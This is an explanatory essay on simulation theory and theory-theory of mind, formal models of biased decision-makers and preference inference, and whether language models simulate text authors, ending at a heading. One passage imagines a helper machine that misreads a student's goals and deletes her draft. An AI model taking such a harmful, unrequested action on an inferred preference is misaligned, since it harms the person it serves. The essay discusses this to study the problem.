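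Heal calls the remaining kind of simulation *co-cognition*, which means following another person's thinking by thinking about the same subject matter. To predict which train a colleague will catch, we look at the timetable and work out which one gets her to her meeting on time. We think about trains and don't use any knowledge of how her mind works. But if she habitually confuses the weekday and weekend columns, we have to learn that as a fact about her, because thinking harder about trains won't reveal it. The restriction follows from what co-cognition is. Working out what the timetable supports tells us what she ought to conclude, which matches what she does conclude only if she gets it right or makes the same mistakes as we do.

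Heal also thinks that we can know part of this by reflection alone. In a 1998 passage that the encyclopedia quotes, she calls it "confused" to hold, as many do, that only scientific investigation can establish how far we understand each other by simulation. She gives the same reason as in the doctor example, that we can't work out the doctor's conclusion without thinking about the symptoms. We don't need an experiment to know this, any more than we need one to know that checking a sum involves arithmetic.

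The claim concerns what Heal calls the personal level, meaning what people do when they understand each other, not the machinery that lets them do it. We can't learn by reflection whether the machinery that predicts which train a colleague will take also picks our own, or how often people are rational enough for the method to succeed. Nichols and Stich, in *Rethinking Co-cognition*, call the thesis vague and contentious. The charge of vagueness has some force, because a theory-theorist can agree that predicting the colleague's choice involves thinking about trains, and Heal's statement that simulation has a "substantial" role doesn't settle how much of the prediction simulation explains.

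### Quirks that nobody has heard of

Stich and Nichols (1992), in *Folk Psychology*, begin their objection with an advantage of simulation, which is that the simulator doesn't need to know how the thing simulated works. If an aeroplane has a tendency that nobody suspected, a good enough model of it will have the tendency too. The same should be true when people use their own decision-making system as a model of someone else's. If everybody's system has an unsuspected quirk, a simulator who supplies the right pretend inputs will reproduce the quirk and so predict it. Someone who predicts from a theory will miss any quirk that the theory leaves out.

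Stich and Nichols call a prediction "cognitively penetrable" if its accuracy depends on what the predictor knows about how minds work. Their test is to find a quirk that most people have but few know about, and see whether people predict it.

One of their examples comes from Nisbett and Ross. A man in a shopping centre invites passers-by to rate a row of identical nightgowns or tights and keep the one they select. Most of us think we would notice that the garments were much alike and pick one at random. In the experiment, people strongly preferred the garments on the right. Virtually all of them denied that position had influenced their choice, and many seemed annoyed by the question or worried about the experimenter's sanity.

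This example is weaker evidence than it seems. The preference may come from looking along the row, perhaps because the garment a person examines last has an advantage. Someone who only imagines a row of similar nightgowns doesn't look along it, so she could have the same bias without anything triggering it.

### Langer's lottery tickets

Most of the dispute has been about another example. In a study published in 1975, the psychologist Ellen Langer ran a football pool in an insurance office just before the Super Bowl. Tickets cost $1 and the pot was $53, so a ticket was worth about a dollar on average. Langer let some workers choose their tickets and handed tickets to the rest. The day before the game, she offered to buy the tickets back. Workers who had been handed a ticket wanted $1.96 on average, while those who had chosen one wanted $8.67. Choosing a ticket doesn't improve its chances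 of winning, and Langer called the effect the illusion of control.

Stich and Nichols read a description of the experiment to a group of undergraduates, who predicted no significant difference between the two prices. Goldman and the psychologist Paul Harris, another defender of simulation, objected that the students had little chance to simulate properly. The students heard about both conditions and answered within a minute or two, whereas each of Langer's workers had experienced only one condition and had kept the ticket for days. Stich and Nichols agreed that this criticism was fair.

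Nichols, Stich and colleagues then ran a better test, reported in *Varieties of Off-Line Simulation* (1996). They first checked that the effect appears without a long delay. Thirty people came in one at a time to judge whether 15 sentences were grammatical, and each got a ticket for a $30 lottery as a reward. The experimenter gave half of them a particular ticket and let the other half pick one of three. Judging the sentences took about five minutes. The experimenter then explained that he might need to buy some tickets back, and asked each person to write down a selling price.

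Next, the researchers filmed a man who was secretly working with them as he went through the same procedure. They made two versions, which differed only in the first two minutes, when he either received a ticket or chose one. Each observer watched one version and predicted both his answers about the sentences and his price. Thirty-nine observers watched the version in which he received a ticket, and 38 watched the version in which he chose one.

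| Average price | Without a choice of ticket | With a choice of ticket |
|---|---|---|
| Langer's office workers | $1.96 | $8.67 |
| The 30 participants in the later experiment | $1.60 | $6.29 |
| Observers' predictions | $9.37 | $7.82 |
| Observers' predictions, leaving out those above $15 | $3.47 | $4.62 |

Again, the participants who chose a ticket wanted about four times as much as the others. This difference was statistically significant (p < 0.05), but neither difference between the two groups of observers was.

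Nichols and colleagues argue that a simulator can make a systematic mistake only if her decision-making system differs from the other person's or she gives it the wrong pretend inputs. Observers and participants came from the same population, so their systems should have been alike. The inputs were about as good as they could be, since the observers watched the man throughout, and those interviewed afterwards all remembered whether he had chosen his ticket. Simulation therefore has no obvious explanation for the mistake, while theory-theory can easily explain it by saying that folk psychology includes nothing about this effect.

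The numbers support a weaker conclusion than this. Leaving out the predictions above $15 cut one group's average from $9.37 to $3.47, so the guesses varied enormously, and a test on them could easily miss a real difference. In the trimmed figures, the observers expected a price $1.15 higher from the man who had chosen, while the actual difference was $4.69. They may have expected no difference, or a small one in the right direction. Showing that they underestimated it would require comparing the predicted difference directly with the actual one.

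The effect itself is also in question, because Kühberger and colleagues had trouble producing it. In *Choice Effects and the Ineffectiveness of Simulation*, Nichols, Stich and Leslie concede that it is considerably harder to produce than people had assumed and needs more study. They maintain that their own evidence stands, because their participants showed the effect and their observers didn't predict it. But that evidence comes from 15 people in each condition. If the result was a fluke, the observers who predicted no difference were right about how people generally behave. If the effect is real but depends on some unknown detail of the situation, the observers may have needed to know that detail to simulate it. Either way, the experiment is weaker evidence against simulation than it first appeared.

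### Wrong inputs, or the wrong kind of case?

A defender of simulation can still argue that the observers' simulations had the wrong inputs. The participants owned a ticket and might win $30 with it, while the observers were watching a film. People tend to put a higher price on things they own, which economists call the endowment effect, and they are often reluctant to swap even one lottery ticket for another. If choosing a ticket affects people by making them more attached to it, an observer could remember that the man had chosen his ticket and still not feel that attachment when imagining being in his place.

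This may be true, but a defender needs some independent reason to think that attachment is hard to imagine. Otherwise she could explain away any failed prediction by saying that the inputs must have been wrong. Researchers could test the explanation by letting the observers choose tickets of their own before they watch the film. If missing attachment was the problem, the observers should then predict higher prices for a man who chooses. But if the explanation is right and we can't imagine the influence of ownership, simulation won't work for many ordinary decisions.

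Heal can reply that nobody should have expected simulation to work here. Choosing a ticket is no reason to think it is worth more, so the step from choosing it to setting a high price isn't rationally intelligible. Co-cognition even seems to predict what the observers did. An observer who thinks about the ticket, its chances and the $30 prize will find nothing that makes a chosen ticket more valuable, so they will predict about the same price in both cases. The experiment therefore bears mainly on Goldman's version of simulation, in which the observer runs the same system that produces the quirk.

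Stich and Nichols object that restricting simulation to rational processes is unprincipled, and one of Harris's examples helps to show why. To predict which sentences other English speakers will find ungrammatical, we plausibly read each sentence, notice whether it sounds wrong to us, and assume it will sound the same to them. Nichols and colleagues, who reject simulation as an account of how we predict behaviour, find it quite plausible here. In their film experiment, the observers' predictions about the sentences agreed with the researchers' judgements 84% of the time. But we don't reason our way to the judgement that a sentence sounds wrong. If we can simulate that judgement, our success depends on sharing the other person's ear for grammar, whether or not the process is rational. Heal's argument may give us no reason to expect simulation outside rational thought, but simulation could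 still happen there.

In *Cognitive Penetrability, Rationality and Restricted Simulation*, Stich and Nichols (1997) give up part of their earlier argument, conceding that cognitive penetrability doesn't settle the matter. They also argue that "simulation" covers so many different processes that it isn't useful to ask which side is right. In *Rethinking Co-cognition*, they explain that what people know or believe can affect the mechanisms that simulation theorists propose. For instance, somebody who has read about Langer's experiment might imagine the attachment more vividly, or run the simulation as before and then raise the resulting price. So a prediction that improves with knowledge about minds may still have come from simulation. They still think that anyone who believes we predict behaviour by feeding pretended beliefs and wants into our own decision-making system needs to explain the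 mistaken predictions.

### Errors that don't come from oneself

Simulation theorists can still cite egocentric errors, in which predictions lean towards what the predictor herself believes, wants or feels. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Rebecca Saxe (2005) among those who disagree that these errors support simulation. If people systematically err in some other direction, a mistaken rule explains the errors better.

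Stich and Nichols describe errors of this kind in experiments by Heinz Wimmer and colleagues. Two children sat facing each other with a closed box between them. One of them looked inside, or the experimenter told her what was in it. When asked whether the other child knew what was in the box, most three-year-olds and some four-year-olds said she didn't, even though they had seen her look. They hardly ever made this mistake about themselves.

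A second experiment tested knowledge by inference. A child and another person both saw that a container held only chocolate nuts. The experimenter then moved one nut into an opaque bag while the other person couldn't see, and told that person that something from the container was now in the bag. The other person could therefore infer that the bag held a chocolate nut. Four- and five-year-olds made this inference when they were in the other person's position, but a substantial majority of the four-year-olds said that the other person didn't know what was in the bag. Six-year-olds generally answered correctly about both themselves and the other person.

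A child who failed to set aside her own knowledge would say that the other person knew too. The four-year-olds made the opposite error. They seem to have been using a rule such as "people know what they have seen", which is true but omits what people know by inference. A simulation theorist could say that the question asks the child to judge what the other person knows and doesn't invite her to take that person's place. Davies suspected the same of Perner and Howes's question about the chocolates. That could explain why these children didn't simulate, but it would mean accepting that they answered by applying a rule. Together, egocentric errors and errors like these support a hybrid account better than they support either simulation or theory alone.

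The adults' error about the lottery tickets is harder to classify. Nichols and colleagues assume that the observers would have set the same prices as the participants if given the chance. If so, observers who projected their own reactions would have predicted the effect. If the observers projected anything, it was the detached view of someone with no ticket to sell, which again raises the question of whether they had the right inputs.

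### The shared-bias condition

The dispute over the tickets depends on the general question of when a simulator can predict a bias. The other person's decision process, D_other, turns their actual beliefs, wants and circumstances, *x*, into a decision. The simulator runs her own process, D_self, on pretend inputs, *x′*.

What the other person decides: D_other(x)

What the simulator predicts: D_self(x′)

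In these terms, the two conditions that Davies quotes from Goldman are that *x′* matches *x* and that D_self matches D_other. The process need not be rational. If it contains a bias, the bias will show in both people's decisions. If either condition fails, the results may still match by luck, as when a missing bias and a wrong input cancel out, but the simulator can't rely on that. So *a simulator reliably reproduces a bias she knows nothing about only if she has the bias herself and supplies the right inputs*. We can call this the shared-bias condition.

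In Peter Wason's selection task, people see four cards showing A, B, 1 and 2, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. They are asked to check the rule that a card with an A on one side has a 1 on the other. They need to turn over the A, and also the 2, because an A on the back of the 2 would break the rule. Most people turn over the A but miss the 2, and many turn over the 1, which can't break the rule whatever is on the back.

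Someone who makes this mistake and predicts other people by simulating them will expect them to turn over the A and the 1. She will often be right, without knowing that it is a mistake. A logician who sees the solution at once and predicts the same way will expect the A and the 2, and will usually be wrong. She can do better by reading about Wason's results and predicting from those.

| The predictor | Simulation alone | Theory alone |
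|---|---|---|
| Has the bias and has never heard of it | Predicts the bias | Misses it |
| Lacks the bias but knows about it | Misses it | Predicts the bias |
| Has the bias and knows about it | Predicts the bias | Predicts the bias |
| Lacks the bias and has never heard of it | Misses it | Misses it |

In the table, we assume that the predictor has the other person's situation right, which matters for both theory and simulation. We can infer how someone made a correct prediction only in the first two rows, because both methods give the same answer in the third.

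A simulator can capture some biases that she doesn't share by adding a pretended belief. To predict the bet of a gambler who thinks a coin is due to land tails, she can pretend to believe that too and then decide how to bet. But her ordinary reasoning won't tell her which belief to add. That knowledge is theory, even though she uses it in a simulation. The method is also less useful when the bias lies in how someone infers one belief from another. No single false belief seems to account for failing to turn over the 2, and a logician who pretended to make that mistake would already have to know that people make it.

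The shared-bias condition and Heal's restriction set different limits on what simulation can predict. A grandmaster's moves may be perfectly rational, but a beginner who imagines being in her place will still come up with a beginner's move. The grandmaster has the opposite problem when she tries to predict the beginner, because she can't easily ignore the better move. Heal might say that the grandmaster's reasoning is intelligible to the beginner because he could follow it if someone explained it. That seems right, but to predict the move he has to come up with it himself, which is much harder than following an explanation.

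### Delusion

Delusions are harder to simulate than common biases because the people trying to understand them seldom share them. Someone with the Capgras delusion, for example, believes that an impostor has replaced a person close to them. We can pretend to believe this about our own sister and work out some of what would follow, such as being afraid of the impostor and wanting to find our real sister. But seeing a familiar face gives us no reason to form the belief. Simulation might therefore help us understand the consequences of a delusion but not its origin. It will also mislead us about the consequences if the deluded person doesn't draw the conclusions we would.

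*Simulation and Irrationality* argues that this difficulty supports Heal, because the way we understand deeply irrational states of mind is different in kind from the way we understand each other in everyday life. On this account, co-cognition explains the difference. We can think along with somebody who is choosing a restaurant, but when somebody's thoughts don't make sense to us, we have to explain them from the outside. According to theory-theory, we understand both people by applying a body of knowledge, so there would be no difference in kind.

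Theory-theorists can reply that our everyday theory may contain very little about delusions. Deluded people would then baffle us for the same reason an unfamiliar machine does, and might baffle us less as we learned more. The argument for Heal works only if the difference remains even when we know a great deal about a delusion and can predict what the person will say. It may well remain, since a psychiatrist can presumably predict a patient very well without finding the patient's reasoning any more sensible. But this would show that co-cognition gives us a special kind of understanding, not that we need it for prediction.

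### Does having beliefs require being rational?

Some philosophers think that the concept of belief requires believers to be at least minimally rational, so that someone irrational enough would have no beliefs at all. Smithies, Lennon and Samuels, in *Delusions and Madmen*, call this the Rationality Constraint and count Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett among its adherents. If it is true, every believer's thinking makes some sense, so we can understand at least part of it through co-cognition. Otherwise, there could be believers whom we couldn't understand at all by thinking along with them.

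Smithies and colleagues focus on an argument by David Lewis. According to Lewis, a theoretical term gets its meaning from the causal role that a theory describes. A gluon, for example, is whatever plays the gluon role in particle physics. Physicists had to discover that gluons exist, but it is true by definition that any gluon plays that role. Lewis thinks that "belief" is a term of this kind and that its theory is folk psychology, which we all tacitly know. According to folk psychology, people base their beliefs on perception and reasoning, and their actions on what they believe and want, in ways that are at least minimally rational. It follows that anyone who has beliefs is at least minimally rational.

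Lewis's argument assumes theory-theory, since it treats our grasp of belief as knowledge of a theory. Simulation theorists who reject that assumption would need another argument for the constraint. Heal's a priori claim doesn't provide one, because it is about how we understand people whose thinking makes sense, and leaves open whether people whose thinking makes no sense could have beliefs.

Experiments on reasoning may seem to refute the constraint. Besides Wason's task, Smithies and colleagues cite Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's experiment about Linda, a bright and outspoken woman who studied philosophy and cared deeply about social justice. Most people judged it more probable that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement than that she was a bank teller. This can't be right, because every bank teller who is active in the feminist movement is a bank teller. Psychologists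 have replicated both results many times.

Limited time, memory or attention could cause such mistakes in people whose underlying ability to reason is sound. But Smithies and colleagues can't think of any current research programme in the field that explains all the mistakes this way. The mistakes are too systematic for that, so at least some of them seem to be built into the ability itself.

Even so, psychologists don't conclude that people are thoroughly irrational. Kahneman and Tversky thought that people rely on mental shortcuts that often give reasonable answers but sometimes lead to severe errors. Evolutionary psychologists such as Leda Cosmides and John Tooby are more optimistic. They point out that people do much better on Wason's task when it is about catching cheats, and better with probabilities when the question is about how often something happens. Both groups agree that people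 frequently reason well, though they also frequently reason badly. Smithies and colleagues conclude that the evidence rules out only a constraint that demands perfect rationality, which hardly anyone defends, and Lewis himself wrote that our rationality is "very imperfect".

Smithies and colleagues base their own objection, the Continuity Argument, on imaginary cases. They see a continuum from real people's irrationality to more extreme kinds that nobody has but that we can conceive of, and no point on it where belief must stop. Lewis had imagined a madman whose pain has none of the usual causes or effects, and they imagine people whose beliefs are mad in a similar way. Because Lewis later applied his constraint to communities, so that an individual could be an exception, they imagine whole communities of such people. They accept that these people *ought* to be rational, as anyone with beliefs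 ought to be, but deny that they must be. According to Smithies and colleagues, we can make sense of these people having beliefs because we know from our own case that believing something involves a feeling of conviction.

A defender of the constraint will probably answer that feelings of conviction aren't enough. If a man feels convinced that it is raining, but the feeling has no connection with what he sees, infers or does, it is unclear what makes it a conviction about rain. Smithies and colleagues have to say that the feeling itself does, which is the most disputable part of their view. Still, their argument seems to show that Lewis can't derive the constraint from the definition of "belief" without first persuading us that a belief must play its usual role.

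If they are right, co-cognition would be useless for predicting one of their mad communities, and so would folk psychology, which assumes that people mostly make sense. An outsider could still record what the community's members did and, if their madness had a pattern, build a theory that predicted their behavior. A member might predict the others by consulting her own mind, if she was mad in the same way.

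## How can biases be written into a formal model of an agent?

An outsider can predict a bias that she doesn't share if she has a theory that describes it precisely. Economists, psychologists and computer scientists have written many such theories as formulas or programs. Most of these theories start with a model of someone who makes random mistakes but has no bias.

### Noisy rationality

The usual starting point assumes that people tend to pick the better option and err at random, less often when the error would cost them more. The probability of an action *a* is

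P(a) ∝ exp(β × U(a))

where U(a) is the action's expected utility, meaning how much the person values its likely results, and β sets how reliably they choose. With β at 0, they choose at random. As β grows, they come closer to always choosing the best option. Researchers call this noisy rationality, Boltzmann rationality or softmax choice.

In the earlier choice between $5 for certain and a 50% chance of $12, the options are worth 5 and 6 if utility is just money. With β at 1, the probability of taking the gamble is e⁶ / (e⁵ + e⁶), or about 73%. Lowering β toward zero brings this probability closer to half, and raising β brings it closer to 1. Only a negative β would bring it below half, and that would describe someone who tends to choose whatever they value less.

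Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, used noisy rationality as the forward model and inverted it with Bayes' rule, the formula given earlier, to infer goals from actions. They compared the model's inferences with those of 16 people who watched a dot move through mazes with three marked goals and rated how likely each goal was. In some mazes, the dot went around a wall when it could have taken a shortcut through a gap. People then rated the goal that the shortcut led to as less likely, and the model also gave it a lower probability.

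When the model allowed the dot to change its goal, its inferences correlated with people's ratings at 0.97. When the model assumed one fixed goal, the correlation was 0.82. The fixed-goal version could explain a detour only as noise, so it fitted best with a low β. In general, anything a model leaves out will look like randomness in the person. The 0.97 is less impressive given that a crude version, which assumed the goal was probably whatever the dot had last moved towards, reached 0.96. The experiment tested how people interpret behaviour, not whether their own choices follow the formula.

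An observer who assumes noisy rationality can treat one odd choice as a random error, but not the same odd choice made repeatedly. Suppose the observer thinks it equally likely that a woman wants the highest average payoff or that she dislikes risk so much that the gamble is worth only 4 to her. With β at 1, each time she takes the $5, the odds that she dislikes risk rise by a factor of e, or about 2.7. After five such choices, they are 148 to 1. If she actually wants the highest average payoff but keeps giving certainty too much weight, the observer will be almost sure, wrongly, that she dislikes risk.

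### Prospect theory

Prospect theory, which Kahneman and Tversky developed, changes how the person values the options. For gains, it makes two adjustments. Each extra dollar counts for a little less than the one before, and people act as though probabilities were different from what they are. With the values that Tversky and Kahneman estimated in 1992, a gain of x dollars is worth x^0.88, and a half chance gets a weight of about 0.42. So:

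$5 for certain: 5^0.88 ≈ 4.12

Half chance of $12: 0.42 × 12^0.88 ≈ 3.75

The theory therefore predicts that the person will take the $5, but only with both adjustments. With the curved value of money but accurate probabilities, the gamble would be worth 4.45, and the person would still choose it. With the distorted probability but plain dollars, the gamble would be worth 5.05, slightly more than the sure $5.

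We can add noise to this model by putting the new values into the softmax formula:

| β | Chance of taking the $5, if utility is expected money | Chance of taking the $5, under prospect theory |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 27% | 59% |
| 5 | Under 1% | 87% |

The two models measure value on different scales, so the same β need not mean that both people choose equally carefully. But the columns move in opposite directions, because choosing more carefully makes the first person less likely to take the $5 and the second person more likely to. Noise and bias are therefore different assumptions, and an observer who allows only for noise can't reproduce this bias by adjusting β. A language model that predicted people's choices from expected value would make the same mistake, however much randomness it allowed for.

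### False beliefs and temptation

A model can also attribute errors to the person's beliefs or to how they value future rewards. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) does both. It models false beliefs by calculating each action's expected utility from the person's own probabilities, which may be wrong. It models temptation with hyperbolic discounting, which divides a reward's value by 1 + kd, where d is the delay and k is how strongly the person discounts.

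In their example, Alice sets off for a vegetarian café, passes a donut shop on the way and goes in. Suppose the café is worth 10 to her and the donuts 6, the discount rate k is 1, and the donut shop is four steps away and the café six. At the start, the café is worth 10/7 = 1.43 and the donuts 6/5 = 1.2, so she heads for the café. At the door of the donut shop, the donuts are worth their full 6 and the café, still two steps away, is worth 10/3 = 3.33, so she now prefers the donuts.

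Alice is "naive", meaning that she plans as if her later self will weigh the options as she does now. Beth has similar preferences but is "sophisticated". She foresees that she would give in, so she takes a longer route that avoids the shop. In the program, the two differ only in the delay that each uses to predict her own later choices. Beth sets the delay to zero at every step, because that is what it will be when she makes the choice. Alice keeps counting the delay from the time she makes her plan.

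An observer can also invert this model, inferring an agent's beliefs, preferences and degree of discounting together from its choices. In one test, an agent chose the donut chain twice and the café once. Under a model without discounting, these choices implied that the agent preferred donuts, while Evans and colleagues' model gave a 59% probability that it preferred the café. Of 50 people who saw the same choices, 54% said the café, with a margin of 7 points either way, which is consistent with an even split.

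A second experiment gives better evidence that people think about temptation. Participants who knew that the agent was well informed, and who had seen it choose the café before, rated giving in to temptation as the best explanation of a walk like Alice's. People who had neither piece of information explained nearly the same walk more often by ignorance or preference, for example by suggesting that the agent didn't know a closer donut shop was open.

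### Limited planning

Some people know the facts and resist temptation but don't think far enough ahead. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) models an agent that plans a few steps, carries them out and then plans again. The length of each search for a plan is random, with very short and very long searches unlikely. The agent can also slip and do something it didn't plan, or temporarily confuse its goal, as when someone trying to spell "pear" with blocks stacks them to read "paer".

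In one puzzle, an agent wants a red gem behind two locked doors. Each key works only once. The agent uses a key on the first door without collecting the others it needs, and gets stuck at the second. People watching recognised that it wanted the red gem as soon as it opened the first door, even though they could see that it would fail. At that point, the noisy-rationality model lowered the probability that the agent wanted the red gem and shifted towards a yellow gem that the agent could reach without a key. The model assumes that the agent has worked out every consequence in advance, and such an agent would be unlikely to lock itself out of what it wanted.

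Across 16 such scenes, the limited-planning model's inferences correlated with those of 18 people at 0.87, higher than any alternative model's. Models with only random action errors did slightly better on scenes that contained only slips, such as a few false steps. Simple noise therefore seems to model slips well but poor planning badly.

*Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) explains that in the softmax formula for noisy rationality, the chance of choosing an action depends on how good the action is, and not on how hard it is to discover that it is good. Its example is an agent in a maze that prefers an orange star to a blue one, but goes for the blue star when the route to the orange one becomes harder to find. If the best route has not become longer, noisy rationality predicts no change in the agent's choice.

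Their alternative gives the agent a budget, *b*, which limits how long it can search before it has to act. An observer who doesn't know the budget averages over the possibilities:

P(a) = Σ_b P(b) × P(a | the agent stops searching after b steps)

Many search methods can stop at any point and give their best answer so far. With these methods, the observer can get the results for every budget from one long search, which is faster than running a separate search for each.

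Jacob and colleagues first tried this on five artificial agents that looked between 1 and 20 steps ahead in a maze. Their model predicted 44% of the agents' next moves, compared with 20% for noisy rationality, and recovered the budgets almost perfectly. The test favoured their model because they had built the agents to fit it. On data from people describing colours to a partner or playing chess, the model matched or outperformed noisy rationality, and the inferred budgets correlated with the players' skill.

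The grandmaster can use a model of this kind to predict the beginner's moves. She runs her own search and stops it early, which changes how she reasons and not just what she pretends to believe. This is a kind of simulation, but she needs to know roughly when to stop. It also works only if the beginner thinks as she does but for less time. If he considers different moves, she needs a theory of how beginners think.

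### Why behaviour can't separate goals from biases

Each of these models has two parts, a goal and a procedure that turns the goal into choices. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that we can't discover both by watching people, no matter how long we watch.

They write a person's behaviour as π = p(R), where R is the goal, p is the decision procedure, and π specifies what the person does in every situation. Suppose that somebody always takes the $5. All of these pairs predict it:

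| Decision procedure | Goal |
|---|---|
| Gives certainty too much weight | As much money as possible on average |
| Chooses the best option for the goal | Money, with a strong dislike of risk |
| Chooses the worst option for the goal | As little money as possible, with a strong liking for risk |
| Chooses the best option for the goal | To do exactly what this person does |
| Does the same thing whatever the goal | None |

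The third row is the anti-rational counterpart of the second. We can construct such a counterpart for any procedure p and goal R. Let −p be the procedure that does for any goal what p would do for the opposite goal. Then −p with the goal −R produces exactly the same behaviour as p with R, because the two reversals cancel. If p always chooses the best option for its goal, −p always chooses the worst.

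More observation doesn't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation. We can tell bias from random error by checking whether someone's lapses tend in one direction, but only if we first assume a goal, since a choice counts as a lapse only relative to a goal. Earlier, we assumed that the person wanted as much money as possible.

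Some of these pairs seem absurd, but preferring the simplest explanation does not rule them out. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Any pair that fits a person's behaviour contains enough information to generate that behaviour, so no pair can be much simpler than the behaviour. The pair in which the agent does the same thing whatever the goal needs only the behaviour and a few extra symbols, so it is among the simplest. The anti-rational twin adds little more than two minus signs, so it is about as simple as the original.

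They also conjecture that the pair we would consider right is probably *more* complicated than the absurd ones, since it has to record how strong each bias is and where it applies. This is the least certain part of their case. Someone could object that the shortest description of a person's behaviour might well be in terms of her actual goals and reasoning. Even then, the absurd pair could contain that same description, relabelled as a fixed routine with no goal, with almost no added complexity. The right pair could then be about as simple as the absurd one, but not clearly simpler.

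The length of a program also depends on the programming language, and someone could invent a language in which the right pair is very short. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude this by considering only "reasonable" languages, in which simple operations such as reversing a goal have short programs. That seems fair, because designing a language to favour the right pair would require already knowing which pair is right.

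The result matters much more for helping someone than for predicting what they will choose. All the pairs in the table predict the same choices, but a helper who attributed the opposite goal to someone would work against everything that person wanted.

### Extra assumptions and other evidence

People attribute goals and mistakes to one another, and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that we must share assumptions about what people are likely to want and what counts as reasonable, which we couldn't have learned from behaviour alone. They call these normative assumptions. One example is noisy rationality, the assumption that people mostly do what serves their goals, but it is too strong for anyone with a systematic bias.

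Evidence from inside the decision procedure can also help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker with Bob. She has a very strong hand, and she calls when Bob bets confidently. She may want his money and expect to win because her cards are strong. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and expect to lose because he seems confident. If we could read her program, we could see whether it estimated her chances of winning from the cards or from Bob's manner, and whether it called when those chances were high or low. But we would have to know what the parts of the program represented, and nobody has labelled the parts of a brain in that way.

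Knowing someone's bias can even make their goal easier to infer. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example with a hole and two rewards of different sizes. A rational agent moves away from the hole whichever reward it values more, so we can't tell from its choice which one it prefers. An optimistic agent risks falling into the hole to go for the larger reward, which shows its preference.

Assuming the wrong bias can be worse than assuming none. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline. The sensible explanation is that she misjudged how long it would take. An observer that assumed all mistakes came from hyperbolic discounting might instead conclude that she enjoys writing late at night, and a machine built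 to help her might act on that conclusion by deleting the draft so that she could enjoy writing it again.

Shah and colleagues therefore tried to learn the bias from data, by training a neural network to imitate the decision procedure. They needed extra assumptions to avoid Armstrong and Mindermann's result, so they assumed that a person plans the same way across similar tasks. They also assumed either that the observer knows the person's goal in some of the tasks, or that the person plans nearly perfectly. In the second case, they first trained the network to imitate a perfect planner and then adjusted it to fit the person's behaviour.

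They tested this on 12 simulated agents moving around small grids. Some planned perfectly and others were short-sighted, overconfident, underconfident or prone to temptation, and half of the 12 also chose their actions with some randomness. To score each method, they computed the best plan for the goals it had inferred and measured how much of the possible reward that plan earned under the agent's true goals. They also checked how well the method predicted the agent's moves on new grids.

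| Method | Share of possible reward, average over all agents | Moves predicted, for the agent that planned perfectly |
|---|---|---|
| Assume perfect planning | 67% | 61% |
| Assume noisy rationality | 80% | 60% |
| Learn the procedure from tasks with known goals | 90% | 62% |
| Learn procedure and goals together, starting from a perfect planner | 86% | 64% |
| Learn procedure and goals together, with no such start | 3% | 72% |

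Learning the agent's bias worked better than assuming the wrong one. But the neural network could plan only approximately, and Shah and colleagues thought the harm from this outweighed the benefit of learning the bias. When they replaced the network with an exact planner that made no allowance for particular biases, the inferred goals led to more of the reward for all six agents that chose without noise. For the agent that planned perfectly, the score rose from 87% with known goals to 98%. With noisy agents, the exact planner often did very badly, scoring only 9% for two of them, so their pessimism about learning biases seems to hold mainly for agents that don't make random errors. They did not test real people, whose biases may change from one task to another.

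The last row of the table shows what can happen without an assumption about how well the agent plans. That version learned almost nothing about what the agents wanted. Yet it was better than any other method in the table at predicting the moves of the perfect planner and of the biased agents that chose without noise. Armstrong and Mindermann's result allows for this, since a wrong goal and a wrong procedure can together produce the right behaviour. A language model could likewise predict what people will do from a mistaken account of what they want.

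## Does learning to predict text amount to simulating its authors?

Training on text rewards a language model for inferring what authors believe, want and can do, but it could do this without simulating them. Even so, several well-known accounts describe language models as simulators or actors, though not all in the same sense.

### Inferring the author

We can write Andreas's argument as a sum over all the authors who might have written the text so far:

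P(next words | text so far) = Σ P(author | text so far) × P(next words | author, text so far)

An "author" here is a combination of beliefs, wants and abilities. The probability of the next word can be written as a sum over possible authors. Each term multiplies the probability of an author given the text so far (an inverse model of the author) by the probability that this author would continue the text with that word (a forward model). A perfect predictor has to produce the same probabilities as this sum, although it needn't calculate them this way.

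Andreas's toy encyclopedia shows how quickly the first factor can narrow down the author. An author who believes only the propositions in set A always writes A-type propositions, while one who believes both sets writes them about half the time, if the sets are equally large and don't overlap. After five A-type propositions in a row, the first kind of author is 32 times as likely as the second. Authors who believed only A, only B, or both each wrote a third of the training articles. Those who believe both will occasionally write five propositions of one type by chance, so even a perfect guesser would be wrong about one article in 48. The 98% accuracy of Andreas's probe is therefore about as good as five propositions allow. When the network wrote its own articles, 31% fitted an author who believed only A, 33% fitted one who believed only B, and the other 36% fitted only an author who believed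 both.

Andreas claims that real language models sometimes infer partial representations of what an author, or a person in the text, believes, wants and intends, and that these representations then influence what the models write. For beliefs, he cites experiments by Li and colleagues on text adventures and simple laboratory instructions. Probes recovered facts about objects, such as whether a beaker was empty, with up to 97% accuracy, even when the text only implied them. After the researchers edited the model's representation of a beaker so that it represented the beaker as empty, the model never wrote an instruction to pour it out. But whoever writes a laboratory instruction normally has true beliefs about the beaker, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the model represents the writer's belief or just the beaker.

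For desires, Andreas uses a set of questions that Lin and colleagues chose because the most common answer on the internet is wrong. A model answered truthfully about 38% of the time with an ordinary prompt, 58% with a prompt that attributed the answers to a Professor Smith who had thought about them carefully, and less than 20% with a prompt full of conspiracy theories. None of the prompts contained information about the questions, so the model must have been able to produce some correct answers that it didn't give when the prompt suggested a less reliable speaker. It may have inferred that the professor wanted to tell the truth, or it may have learned only that accurate statements tend to follow scholarly ones.

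These experiments used models from 2022 or earlier, and Andreas says they reveal narrow slices of an author's state of mind. He also describes a failure in which a model wrote as someone who had never eaten grilled cheese before their mother died, then had the same person recall that she always made it for them. No coherent author would write that, so the model had failed to keep its narrator consistent for two sentences.

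### Simulators and role play

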